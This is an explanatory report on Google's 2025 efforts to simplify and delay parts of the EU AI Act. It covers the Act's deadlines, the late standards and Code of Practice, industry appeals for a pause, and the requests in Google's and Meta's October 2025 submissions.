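# Google's 2025 push to simplify and delay the EU AI Act

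## The AI Act's duties and deadlines, and what was late in 2025

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages over the following years. It binds any company that places an AI system or model on the EU market, wherever the company is headquartered, so it applies to Google as it does to European developers.

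In 2025, as the early duties began to apply, Google asked the EU to ease parts of the Act. The most senior Google executive to speak on the subject was Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google and its parent company Alphabet, who oversees legal work and relations with governments. CCIA Europe, the Brussels arm of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, separately asked for a pause in applying the law. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reported in July 2025 that the group's members included Alphabet, Meta and Apple. CCIA Europe's positions are joint, so they may differ from Google's own requests.

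Much of the dispute was about timing. Companies argued that the Act's duties would take effect before the technical documents explaining how to meet them were available. Official records support this claim for one large part of the Act.

### What the Act regulates

Most of the Act sorts AI systems by what people use them for. Article 5 of the 2024 text, which AGORA's *EU AI Act* reproduces, bans eight kinds of use outright. They include the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, and inferring employees' emotions at work for anything other than medical or safety reasons.

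High-risk systems are legal but carry the heaviest duties. A system can be high-risk under either of two annexes to the Act. Annex III lists sensitive uses in eight areas, such as education, employment and law enforcement. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives the example of CV-sorting software for recruitment. Annex I lists existing EU product laws. An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. The Commission's example is AI in robot-assisted surgery.

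An AI system listed in Annex III is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider decides this itself, but the original Act requires it to document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The exception never applies to systems that profile people.

A "provider" is a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of its data, keep logs, write technical documentation and make human oversight possible. It must also put the system through a conformity assessment (a check against the Act's requirements) before sale. An organisation that uses someone else's system in its work is a "deployer" and has fewer duties.

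Article 50 contains the transparency rules. Chatbot providers must make sure people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that others can detect it as artificial. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". Deployers must disclose deepfakes. The risk rules impose no duties for systems outside all these classes. The European Commission's published answers on the law cite an estimate, made when the Act was proposed, that 85% of AI systems fall into this group.

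General-purpose AI models have a chapter of their own. Parliament and the Council added it while negotiating the law, according to Marcelin and Killmayer's *AI Act implementation timeline* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. Such a model can do many different tasks, so its eventual use is a poor guide to how to regulate it, and the chapter looks at capabilities instead. The Commission's rule of thumb is that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, images or video. Its provider must:

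- keep technical documentation for the regulators;
- give information to companies that build the model into their own systems;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training content.

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has systemic risk, meaning that its effects could spread across the EU market or society as a whole. The provider then has two weeks to notify the Commission, and must assess and reduce those risks. It can argue that its model should not be classified this way, but the extra duties apply while the Commission considers the argument.

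### The original timetable

The original version of the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* has four main dates. Companies faced these dates throughout 2025. In 2026, the EU postponed both high-risk dates.

| Date | What starts to apply |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices; duty to ensure that staff understand AI ("AI literacy") |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models; deadline for member states to name their national authorities |
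| 2 August 2026 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses; Article 50; enforcement at national and EU level |
| 2 August 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex I products |

General-purpose models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025 had until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Providers of newer models had to comply from 2 August 2025, but the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Office could from then on demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, require a provider to reduce risks, order a model off the market, and fine a provider up to 3% of its global annual turnover. During the year in between, a provider that did not comply was breaking the law, but the Office could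 not yet fine it. The Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with the companies during that year.

### How a company finds out what a duty means

The Act states many of its duties in general terms. Article 9, for instance, requires the provider of a high-risk system to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, but sets no threshold for "acceptable". The Act relies on three kinds of document to give engineers the specifics they need.

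Harmonised standards are technical specifications for meeting the law's requirements. The European Commission orders them, and two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write them through a joint committee of experts from industry, academia and civil society. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each published standard and, if satisfied, puts a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Any system that follows the standard then benefits from a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities have to show that the system breaks the rules, rather than the company having to show that it complies. For the AI Act, the Commission ordered standards in ten areas, all for high-risk systems, including risk management, data quality and cybersecurity.

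Guidelines explain how the Commission interprets the Act, often with worked examples. Article 6 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on the high-risk class, with a comprehensive list of examples of systems that are high-risk and systems that are not.

A code of practice is a voluntary set of commitments. A company that signs one can use it to demonstrate compliance, while a company that doesn't must show the Commission another adequate means of complying. Codes give less legal protection than standards because they carry no presumption of conformity. The Code of Practice covers general-purpose models, and a separate transparency code covers the marking of AI content under Article 50.

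### What was late, and by how much

The standards were the furthest behind schedule. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for them in May 2023, while Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the Act, and set a deadline of 30 April 2025. By September 2024 the two bodies were reporting "significant delays", according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). Kroet's *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (2025) reports that they told Euronews two weeks before the deadline that the work would extend into 2026.

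The Commission's decision of June 2025 replaced the original order and set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, about ten weeks later. That deadline seemed unrealistic, given what the standards bodies had said in April. But the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) reproduces slides for national officials in which the standards bodies gave the new deadline as August 2026. The signed decision is the better authority on the deadline, but the slides gave a more realistic delivery date for the first standards, the third or fourth quarter of 2026.

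That is 14 to 20 months after the original deadline. The Annex III duties were to begin on 2 August 2026, so the first standards would arrive at roughly the same time or up to five months later. The Commission still had to review them before they carried any presumption of conformity. Marcelin and Killmayer note that the Commission's Joint Research Centre had called it crucial that the standards come out before the duties began.

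CEN and CENELEC attributed the delay to the technical novelty of the work, the time it takes to reach consensus, and an influx of experts who had never drafted a standard. In October 2025 they adopted what they called exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the fourth quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed texts, and a plan to skip the final vote if the public consultation goes well. *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*, from CADE, a civil-society project that follows standard-setting, later gave April 2027 as the date for several of the standards.

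The Code of Practice was due in May 2025 and was also late, by about ten weeks. The law firm Arendt's chronology of the Act gives 2 May as the milestone for codes and 10 July as the day the Code came out. Providers of general-purpose models had 23 days with the final text before their duties began on 2 August. The Commission and the AI Board, which brings together the member states, did not confirm that the Code was adequate until 1 August. Large developers could follow the drafts as they appeared, but they could not be sure what would be in the text they would be signing.

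Some of the guidelines that companies lacked in mid-2025 were not yet overdue. The Commission had until 2 February 2026 to publish its guidance on which systems are high-risk. The companies' complaint was really about the Act itself, which allowed only six months between that guidance and the duties it explained. In November 2025 the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), its proposal to amend the Act, listed a dozen sets of guidelines still in preparation, including guidelines on Article 50 and on the requirements for high-risk systems.

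Member states were also supposed to name their national authorities by 2 August 2025, but in the same proposal the Commission acknowledged delays in naming them and in designating the bodies that carry out conformity assessments. It accepted that all these delays could significantly raise compliance costs.

Companies could still comply despite the delays. Standards are voluntary, and a company can meet Article 9 by its own methods. It would then have to defend those methods to a regulator, and perhaps redo the work once the standard appeared. A large company can absorb that more easily than a small one.

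### Where Google fits

Google's main model family, Gemini, is general-purpose, so Google had duties from 2 August 2025. Google does not publish how much computation it uses to train Gemini, but the most capable versions very probably took more than 10^25 operations, which would bring the systemic-risk duties as well. Some releases may have had longer to comply, because the European Commission treats every version that a provider derives from one large training run as the same model. A new Gemini release could therefore keep the August 2027 deadline if an earlier version from the same run was on the market before August 2025.

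Google also offers systems that generate text, images and video, which puts it under the marking duty in Article 50.

The high-risk rules affect Google less directly. If a recruitment firm builds a CV-sorting tool on Gemini and sells it under its own name, the firm is the provider of the high-risk system and carries the main duties, while Google must give it the information about the model that it needs to comply. If Google marketed such a tool itself, it would carry the full set of duties. The late standards were therefore a problem for many of Google's business customers, and for Google where it sells products for Annex III uses. They had little effect on its duties as a developer of general-purpose models, for which it had the Code.

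### How the EU changes a law

The Commission could not postpone any of these dates on its own. The Act lets it adjust certain parts directly, such as the list of uses in Annex III and the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk, but changing the dates requires another regulation, which the Commission can only propose. The proposal goes to the European Parliament, elected by EU citizens, and to the Council, made up of ministers from the member states. Each settles its own position. In Parliament, committees prepare a report and the full chamber approves a negotiating mandate. Negotiators from both then meet with the Commission in talks known as trilogues to agree on a single text. Parliament and the Council must both adopt that text before it can appear in the Official Journal and become law.

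The EU's legislative process can be slow. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. According to European Sources Online, a database of EU documents, the Council adopted its position in December 2022, Parliament adopted its own in June 2023, the two reached an informal deal that December, and the Act was published on 12 July 2024. An amendment to delay the Annex III rules had to pass through the same steps before 2 August 2026, or the duties would begin on schedule.

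## Mid-2025: the industry asks for a pause and Google signs the Code of Practice

Poland brought the idea of a delay to the EU's digital ministers on 6 June 2025, while it held the Council's rotating presidency. Its paper for the meeting, the Council of the European Union's *Outcomes of the discussions on simplification activities in the digital field* (2025), lists dozens of ideas for simpler digital rules. One was to reuse a "stop the clock" mechanism from an earlier package on corporate sustainability reporting. If standards or similar tools were not available, the EU would postpone the date a law applies without changing the law's duties. Poland gave the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act (a law on the security of connected products) as examples. It did not say how long the delay should last or which of the AI Act's duties it would cover.

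The Polish presidency had collected the proposals from stakeholders, including thirteen industry associations at a round table in April. CCIA Europe is not listed among the thirteen. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *Keep it simple*, the ministers heard the proposals on 6 June but did not discuss them.

Dariusz Standerski, the Polish official who promoted the mechanism, described two worries about its design to MLex. The rules might never apply if their start date depended on a condition, such as the standards being ready. But if the EU simply added six months, companies might be in the same position when that time ran out.

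### CCIA Europe and the chief executives

On 26 June, as heads of state and government met in Brussels, CCIA Europe asked them to instruct the Commission to postpone implementation of the Act until "all missing elements are in place". It singled out the rules for general-purpose models, which were five weeks away, and wanted the pause to last until the necessary standards were available. It also wanted the Commission to use the time to simplify the law.

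The condition about standards doesn't fit the general-purpose rules very well. The requested standards covered only high-risk systems, so their arrival would have had no bearing on when the rules for models like Gemini could start. The developers of those models lacked the Code of Practice, which the Commission published two weeks later.

The chief executives' letter followed on 3 July. It came from the EU AI Champions Initiative, a group of European companies led by the venture capital firm General Catalyst, and was the only one of the three appeals to specify the length of the delay. The signatories asked for two years, which would have moved the general-purpose duties from August 2025 to August 2027 and the high-risk duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to August 2028. They complained of "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex" EU rules, and pointed out that guidelines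 and standards were unfinished and the Code unpublished. They wanted the extra time partly for companies to prepare and partly for "further simplification of the new rules", so they saw the delay as a first step towards changing the duties as well as the dates.

### Did Google ask for a pause?

Reuters' *EU sticks with timeline for Artificial Intelligence rules* (2025) reported that Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and other US companies, along with Mistral and ASML, had urged the Commission to delay the Act "by years". CADE's *EU rejects delay for AI Act rollout* made much the same claim.

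The letter does not support this, because neither Alphabet nor Meta is on either published list of signatories. The initiative's website lists 58, among them Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, the French developer of general-purpose models. *Major European enterprises urge EU to 'stop the clock' on AI Act*, published by RCR Wireless, lists only 50, probably because some companies joined later. Reuters most likely combined the chief executives' letter, which did ask for a pause of years, with an appeal from CCIA Europe, an association to which Alphabet and Meta belong.

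By the end of July 2025, Google belonged to an association that wanted a pause, but there is no good evidence that Google had publicly called for one itself. It didn't ask for a delay in its main public statements of the period. In its February papers on the draft Code, Google called for changes to the text, and Walker didn't ask for a postponement when he announced on 30 July that Google would sign. Google may have argued for a delay in private.

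### The Commission refuses, with some room left

The Commission responded to the request on 4 July, when its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that there was "no stop the clock", no grace period and no pause (European Commission, *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025*, 2025). He said that Parliament and the Council had written the deadlines into the Act, and that the Commission's job was to enforce them.

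This was less final than it sounded. Regnier also mentioned a package of simplification measures due later in the year, which would let the Commission propose new dates. A reporter at the briefing asked about an interview that week with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. According to the reporter, Virkkunen had said that the standards would be ready the next month, that the Commission would then decide whether to stop the clock, and that companies should have a year to comply once the standards were final. The reporter objected that the standards were not due until the following summer. Regnier replied that they would be ready when they were ready, and did not withdraw anything Virkkunen had said. If companies were to have that year, the August 2026 date was already impossible to keep.

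Regnier also left the timing of the Code open. Kroet's *Privacy, consumer groups warn against delays and backtracking on AI Act* reports Regnier as saying that officials were considering putting the Code into practice at the end of 2025. That would have given signatories more time to adopt the voluntary text, while the legal duties still began on 2 August.

Opponents of a delay replied on 9 July with EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025). Its signatories were 43 organisations, including Amnesty International and the consumer federation BEUC, and nine individuals, most of them academics. (Reports of "more than 50 organisations" seem to count the individuals.) They saw no credible evidence that deregulation was necessary, and asked for an impact assessment and a public consultation before any change.

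Their sharpest argument was that industry was mainly responsible for the slow work on standards, so it should not use the delay as a reason to postpone the law. Companies do supply many of the experts on the standards committees. But the standards bodies had given other causes, such as the novelty of the subject and the number of people new to drafting standards, and a committee can be slow without anyone intending it. The argument also applies poorly to a small company that had no seat on the committee and still lacked a standard to follow.

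Their warning about scope seems stronger to me than the argument about blame, if one reads it against the other side's own words.

Poland had borrowed its mechanism from the sustainability package, which also cut back the duties themselves. The signatories cited that package as a case where "simplification" had gone well beyond its stated aim. CCIA Europe and the chief executives had both said openly that they wanted the rules simplified as well as delayed.

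### What Google said about the drafts

While others argued about dates, Google's public complaints were mostly about the Code. In February 2025 Walker called the draft a "step in the wrong direction", as Haeck reported in *EU rules for advanced AI are step in wrong direction, Google says* (2025). Walker objected particularly to its provisions on copyright and third-party testing, and said it was "too soon to tell" whether Google would sign.

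The entry *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025) in Germany's public lobbying register, the Lobbyregister, shows that Google's German subsidiary sent several papers to ministries and members of parliament that month. One is a two-page *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*. Another, the *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, is a joint text by several model developers, so it may not reflect Google's view on every point.

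The final Code of 10 July came somewhat closer to what these companies wanted. For example, the joint paper had asked the drafters to stop treating large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, and the final text no longer includes it among the four risks that every provider of a systemic-risk model must assess. Bitkom's *EU stellt hohe Anforderungen an KI-Anbieter* (2025), a statement by the German digital industry association, describes the final version as simpler than the first drafts and closer to the Act.

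On 30 July, Walker wrote in Google's *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the final version came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals than the initial one had. He still had three reservations: "departures from EU copyright law", "steps that slow approvals", and requirements that expose trade secrets. He explained none of them in the three-paragraph post, so the February papers are the best guide to what Google meant.

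### Copyright

The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets a company copy lawfully accessible works for data mining unless the rightsholder has opted out. Opt-outs for online content must be machine-readable. The copyright policy that the AI Act requires must cover these opt-outs.

The Code turns the policy into specific commitments. A signatory's web crawlers must not bypass paywalls, and must avoid sites that courts or authorities have identified as persistently infringing copyright. They must obey robots.txt, a file that lists which parts of a website crawlers should not access, and other widely used opt-out signals. The signatory must also take proportionate steps to stop its model from producing infringing output, and give rightsholders a contact point for complaints.

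In February, Google had objected to "unworkable third-party opt-outs", to unclear checks on datasets acquired from others, and to rules that would apply outside Europe. The joint paper added that the AI Office would become a copyright regulator, a role it said belongs to the courts. The drafters addressed several of these objections. They dropped the checks on acquired datasets and, in the final chapter, left the interpretation of copyright law to the courts.

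The rest of the complaint is fairly narrow. The Code does add to copyright law on complaints channels and safeguards on a model's output, neither of which the directive requires. The question of territorial reach is more serious, because copyright is normally territorial, so training in the United States falls under US law. But the idea that a provider must respect EU opt-outs wherever it trains its model comes from the preamble to the AI Act, and refusing the Code would not have removed it. Google raised copyright again in its October submission.

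Rightsholders thought the same chapter was too weak. Initiative Urheberrecht (2025), a German alliance of authors and performers, called its reliance on robots.txt outdated and impractical, and feared that rightsholders would go years without protection while better opt-out standards were being developed.

### Approvals

"Approvals" is a strange word here, since neither the Act nor the Code requires a provider to get the AI Office's permission before releasing a general-purpose model.

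The Code requires work before release only for systemic-risk models. The provider must assess the model's risks, decide whether they are acceptable under criteria it has set, and send the AI Office a report by the time the model goes on the market. A provider acting in good faith can send an interim report and take up to 15 more business days to send the full one.

Google was probably thinking of outside testing. In its February summary, it warned that mandatory third-party risk assessments would create "bottlenecks", and the joint paper called deep access for outside evaluators a "red line". The final Code still requires independent evaluators to test systemic-risk models, unless the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or the provider has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

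The Act requires providers to evaluate these models but does not require outside evaluators, so Google was right that the Code goes further. Outside evaluation could plausibly add weeks to a launch, but it shouldn't block one, because outside tests can run alongside internal ones and the second exception covers a shortage of evaluators.

### Trade secrets

In its February summary, Google objected to giving precise parameter counts (a measure of a model's size) and details of computing infrastructure, energy use and data licences. It proposed broad size bands instead of exact counts.

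The Act itself requires providers to document much of this information, including the number of parameters, the computing resources used in training and the energy consumed, all listed in an annex. The Code supplies a form for recording it. The AI Office sees the regulators' part of the form only on request, and the Act obliges officials to keep trade secrets confidential. Companies that build on the model receive a smaller set of information. Signatories may also remove sensitive details from the safety summaries they publish.

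The greater exposure comes from the public summary of training content, which the Act requires of every provider. In its template for the summary, published in late July, the Commission asks large providers to name the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, measured by the amount of content. A competitor could learn something from that list, so the worry has some basis. But it is mainly an objection to the Act, and Google could not have avoided the problem by refusing to sign the Code.

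### The 8% figure

Walker also wrote that Europe could gain 8%, or €1.4 trillion, a year by 2034 if it adopted AI quickly and widely. The post gives no source for the figure, which very probably comes from a 2024 study of generative AI in the EU that Google commissioned from Implement Consulting Group.

The wording could mislead, because the claim is that annual output would be about 8% higher by 2034, not that it would grow by 8% every year. The EU's economy produces roughly €17.5 trillion a year, and 8% of that is €1.4 trillion. Even if the estimate is right, it covers the benefits of adopting AI, not how much of them would be lost because of the Code. The same is true of the €3.4 trillion by 2030 that CCIA Europe quoted from the Commission in its call for a pause.

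### Who signed

MLex's *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025) notes that Google opted out of none of the Code's measures, despite its reservations. Google could have signed only part of the Code. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the chapter on safety and security, and so avoided the copyright commitments that Google had criticised.

OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to sign before Google did. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in July that the company would probably sign, according to Reuters' *Google to sign EU's AI code of practice despite concerns*, and it did. Meta refused to sign the final version. Its chief lobbyist, Joel Kaplan, had called the requirements of the second draft, from December 2024, "unworkable and technically unfeasible".

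Google and Meta had made similar criticisms in February, so their different choices about signing the Code probably reflect how each weighed the practical consequences. The Act binds both companies regardless, but Meta has to show its compliance without the Code's help and, as Kroet reported in *Google will sign up to EU's AI Code despite concerns*, can expect more inspections. Mistral signed the Code even though it had asked for a two-year pause only weeks earlier, at the start of July.

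## What Google asked for in its October 2025 submission

Less than three months after announcing that it would sign the Code, Google put its requests on the AI Act itself in writing. The Commission was preparing a package of simpler digital rules and had invited comments until 14 October 2025, according to JD Supra's *Digital Omnibus*. Google responded with a 22-page paper, *Call for evidence Digital Omnibus* (2025). Its German subsidiary also sent the paper to members of the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, on 23 October, according to the lobbying register (Lobbyregister, *Plädoyer für die Vereinfachung bestehender Digitalgesetze auf europäischer Ebene*, 2025).

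Google wrote that the Act needed targeted changes in five areas, "not an overhaul." Some of these changes needed a new law, while the Commission could have granted others on its own.

| Google's request | What it would take |
| --- | --- |
| Raise the systemic-risk threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 operations, and study a process based on capabilities | The Commission can change the threshold itself |
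| Apply Article 50 no sooner than six months after the transparency code is final | An amendment to the Act |
| Limit copyright duties to acts that EU copyright law governs | An amendment, or possibly new guidance from the Commission |
| Publish the high-risk guidelines early "and/or defer the deadline" | The Commission writes the guidelines, but a later start for the duties needs an amendment |
| Let developers use sensitive data against bias in all systems and models | An amendment to the Act |

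### The systemic-risk threshold

Google argued that the 10^25 FLOP threshold covers models that are no longer cutting-edge, which dilutes the AI Office's attention, and misses capable models trained more efficiently.

A rule of thumb helps to show which models would change status. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, where parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. (The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four to work out the corrections.) With 15 trillion tokens, the rule gives:

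| Parameters | Training compute | Presumed systemic risk at 10^25 | Presumed systemic risk at 10^26 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 billion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 400 billion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 2 trillion | 1.8 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

At that amount of text, the presumption starts at about 110 billion parameters. Google's change would move it to about 1.1 trillion.

The developer of the 400-billion-parameter model would no longer have the systemic-risk duties but would keep those that apply to every general-purpose model. Some of Google's own models may fall between the two thresholds.

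A higher threshold would exempt older models, but also more of the efficient ones. Google mentioned distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model can gain much of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the compute. Some models also use only part of their parameters for each token, and the rule of thumb counts only those. If a 400-billion-parameter model uses 40 billion at a time, training it on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10^24 operations, which is below even the current threshold.

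Google's capabilities-based process would matter most for models like these, because it would identify models that perform as well as those above 10^26 despite using less compute. But Google proposed the higher threshold outright, and asked the Commission only to determine "whether it is possible" to set up the process. If the Commission had raised the threshold and then found no workable test, it would have had to fall back on Article 51 of the Act, which already lets it classify a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if the model's capabilities are equivalent. It would have to do so model by model, and developers below the threshold have no duty to notify the Commission. The higher threshold therefore makes much less sense without the process.

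Two civil-society groups that opposed changes to the Act, EDRi and the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties), did not discuss the threshold. EDRi (2025) objected generally to amending the Act before there was evidence of how it worked, and the rules for general-purpose models had applied for only about ten weeks. That objection is weaker for the threshold than for other provisions, because a compute threshold can go out of date as developers train bigger models, whether or not anyone has enforced it.

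### Six months for Article 50

In September 2025 the Commission announced a ten-month schedule for the transparency code. Google calculated that this would leave companies less than a month between the final code and 2 August 2026, when Article 50 was to apply. It asked for at least six months between the two, citing the late Code of Practice as a warning. If the transparency code came out in early July 2026, Google's request would mean that Article 50 applied from early January 2027 at the earliest, about five months later than planned.

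Google wrote that crucial work "cannot begin" until the requirements are final. This is a fair point about marking AI content, because the Act calls for marks that work across different companies' systems, and engineers can't build to a shared format before anyone has chosen one. But Google overstated the problem. It had been watermarking AI-generated images with its own tool, SynthID, since 2023.

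Liberties' *Digital Omnibus Simplification Must Not Be Tool for Deregulation* (2025) urged the Commission to reject any postponement of Article 50. It accepted that the article was somewhat unclear and said guidelines would resolve this, but noted that some duties were already clear. For example, deployers must disclose deepfakes and tell people when an emotion-recognition system is analysing them.

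These examples are a good objection to how broad Google's request was. Google wanted to postpone the whole article, yet a company doesn't need a code of practice to label a deepfake or to tell customers that they are talking to a chatbot. The examples don't address the point about machine-readable marking, but delaying that duty alone would have addressed Google's reason and left in place the duties that Liberties named.

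Google's formula also had no end date, so each month of delay to the code would have postponed the law by a month. The Polish official Dariusz Standerski had seen this weakness in conditional delays.

### Copyright outside the EU

Walker had complained in July about "departures from EU copyright law". Google now narrowed that complaint to territorial scope, asking the EU to clarify that copyright duties apply only where EU copyright law governs the act in question. Google argued that developers train their models on data from many jurisdictions, and that applying EU law to all of that training would deter them from releasing models in Europe.

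Google gave "placing a model on the EU market" as an example of an act that EU copyright law governs. This is confusing because, under the AI Act's preamble, doing so already triggers the duty to respect EU opt-outs. Read literally, the example would change very little. Google presumably meant that training in the United States should fall outside the duties even if the model is later sold in Europe.

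Meta (2025) made the same argument more precisely in its submission of 14 October. It identified the passage in the preamble as Recital 106 and argued that a recital should not override the principle that copyright law applies where the copying happens. It also warned that companies could face conflicting legal obligations.

The legal argument has some weight, since recitals explain a law and don't normally create duties. The warning about conflict is weaker, because US law may allow a company to train on works whose owners have opted out but doesn't require it to, so a company can comply with both systems. Neither company answered the preamble's reason for the wide reach, which is that a developer could otherwise gain an advantage in the EU market by training in a country with lower copyright standards.

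### Four words on a high-risk delay

On high-risk systems, Google asked the Commission to "expedite its guidelines well before the February 2026 deadline and/or defer the deadline".

It isn't clear which deadline the last words refer to, though it is probably the start of the high-risk duties in August 2026. Grammatically they point to the February date, but that would mean Google was asking for the same guidelines to come out both earlier and later. Google did not say how long the delay should last or what should end it.

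Under the heading of Article 50, Google asked for "reasonable implementation periods" for any duty that depends on unfinished codes, implementing acts or standards. This would also have postponed the high-risk duties, though Google didn't say by how long. It was much more specific about the EU's product-security laws, writing that standards should come out at least 12 months before enforcement and that the enforcement date should move if they were late. It didn't make the same request for the AI Act.

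Google's associations did ask for a delay. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026), an analysis by two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, quotes CCIA's answer to the same call for evidence. CCIA wrote that the "first priority" should be to delay the Act until at least 12 months after the relevant guidance, codes or standards were available. DigitalEurope, another association with large US technology companies among its members, wanted the high-risk rules to apply 12 months after the standards were available. The two campaign groups were looking for the influence of large technology companies, and they quote Google on cookies and bias data but not on delay. Business and Human Rights Centre's *EU* lists Google among the companies that did not respond when invited to comment on the analysis.

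EDRi objected to a delay mainly because it would create the uncertainty it was supposed to reduce. Companies had been preparing for more than a year, and a postponement would penalize those that had started early. It would also encourage others to stop work in case the EU cut the rules altogether. The objection seems right for a delay that comes with promises of further simplification, as in several of the industry's appeals. It is less convincing for a postponement to a fixed date with the duties unchanged, because the early work would still be useful.

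EDRi also gave examples of harm from facial recognition, including Hungary's decision to allow live facial recognition to identify people at banned Pride marches. The Act's ban on certain live uses by police had applied since February 2025, so delaying the high-risk rules would not have changed it. EDRi's Austrian example is more relevant because the high-risk rules cover facial recognition on recorded images, and a delay would have left people without those rules' protection for longer. Police in Austria had used such a system without a clear legal basis, and a faulty match had put someone in prison for two months.

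### Who decides what is high-risk

Google's fourth request was mostly about the content of the guidelines. It wanted concrete examples of systems that are not high-risk, and its opponents broadly agreed on this. Liberties complained that nobody had explained terms such as "narrow procedural task", and EDRi wrote that companies needed clear guidance more than changes to the law.

The Act already let providers exempt their own low-risk Annex III systems, but Google and Liberties disagreed over how generous the guidelines on these exemptions should be. Google wanted regulators to accept a documented, good-faith assessment as sufficient and not to second-guess its conclusion "without evidence". Liberties feared that weaker requirements for justifying an exemption would reduce accountability, and that tools that rank or score people could escape oversight by influencing decisions only indirectly.

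Google's version keeps the documentation requirement, and Google did not ask the EU in its submission to drop the duty to register exempted systems. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl show that two industry associations, DigitalEurope and Dot Europe, did ask for that. Still, presuming that the provider's conclusion is right would make errors harder to correct. A regulator often needs to examine a system to find evidence of an error, and under Google's rule it might need that evidence before it could challenge the provider.

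Google also wanted a system to count as high-risk only if the provider "positively states" in its documentation or marketing that the system is for a high-risk use. Its example was a general advertising tool that a customer occasionally uses to place a job ad. This bears on Google's own advertising business, since Annex III lists targeted job advertisements among the recruitment uses. The example is reasonable, because a provider can't foresee everything its customers do. The Act already deals with part of the problem by passing the provider's duties to a customer who starts using a system for a high-risk purpose. But under a test based only on positive statements, a company could sell a scoring tool mainly to recruiters, describe it as software for sorting documents, and leave its customers with the duties.

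Finally, Google asked that the guidelines treat the exemptions listed in the Act as examples, so that other low-risk systems could qualify too. The guidelines probably could not have done this, because the Act gives the Commission a separate power to add exemptions, which would have little purpose if the list were open-ended.

### Sensitive data against bias

EU data protection law gives special protection to information such as a person's health, ethnicity or religion. Article 10(5) of the AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems process such data when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Google asked the EU to extend that permission to all AI systems and to general-purpose models.

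A developer can't easily check whether a model treats ethnic groups differently without some data on ethnicity, and a biased general-purpose model can pass its bias to every product built on it. When a high-risk system inherits that bias, the model's developer may have the best chance of correcting it, but Article 10(5) does not cover that developer.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl replied that statistical corrections for bias often fail, and that a wider permission to use sensitive data for them would let large companies collect more of it while appearing ethical. The failure of these corrections is as much a reason to improve the methods as to ban them. The risk of companies collecting more sensitive data depends on the safeguards. Article 10(5) requires providers to try other data first, restrict access, and delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. Google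 did not say whether these conditions should apply to the wider permission. A regulator can check them against one defined use for a high-risk hiring tool, but this is much harder for a model with millions of uses.

### Meta's submission

Meta asked for far more than Google did. It wanted the EU to pause implementation and enforcement of the whole Act and use the time to rewrite it. Meta proposed deleting the chapter on general-purpose models, narrowing the high-risk rules, and delaying those rules until standards and guidance were "firmly in place". It also wanted fewer national authorities, because it calculated that a company might have to deal with more than 130 of them after an incident.

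Both companies criticised the 10^25 threshold, but Meta's criticism would apply to any compute threshold. Meta pointed to efficient models such as DeepSeek's R1 and argued that compute is a poor guide to danger, because a small model built for influence operations might be harmful and an enormous translation model harmless. The Act partly addresses the case of the translation model, since its provider can argue that the presumption should not apply.

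Meta also objected that developers can't measure training compute precisely, and noted that the AI Office accepts a 30% margin of error. An error of that size could affect whether a model crosses the current threshold only if the estimate is between roughly 0.8 and 1.4 × 10^25. Even if an estimate of 3.6 × 10^25 were 30% off, the true figure would be at least 2.5 × 10^25, well above the threshold.

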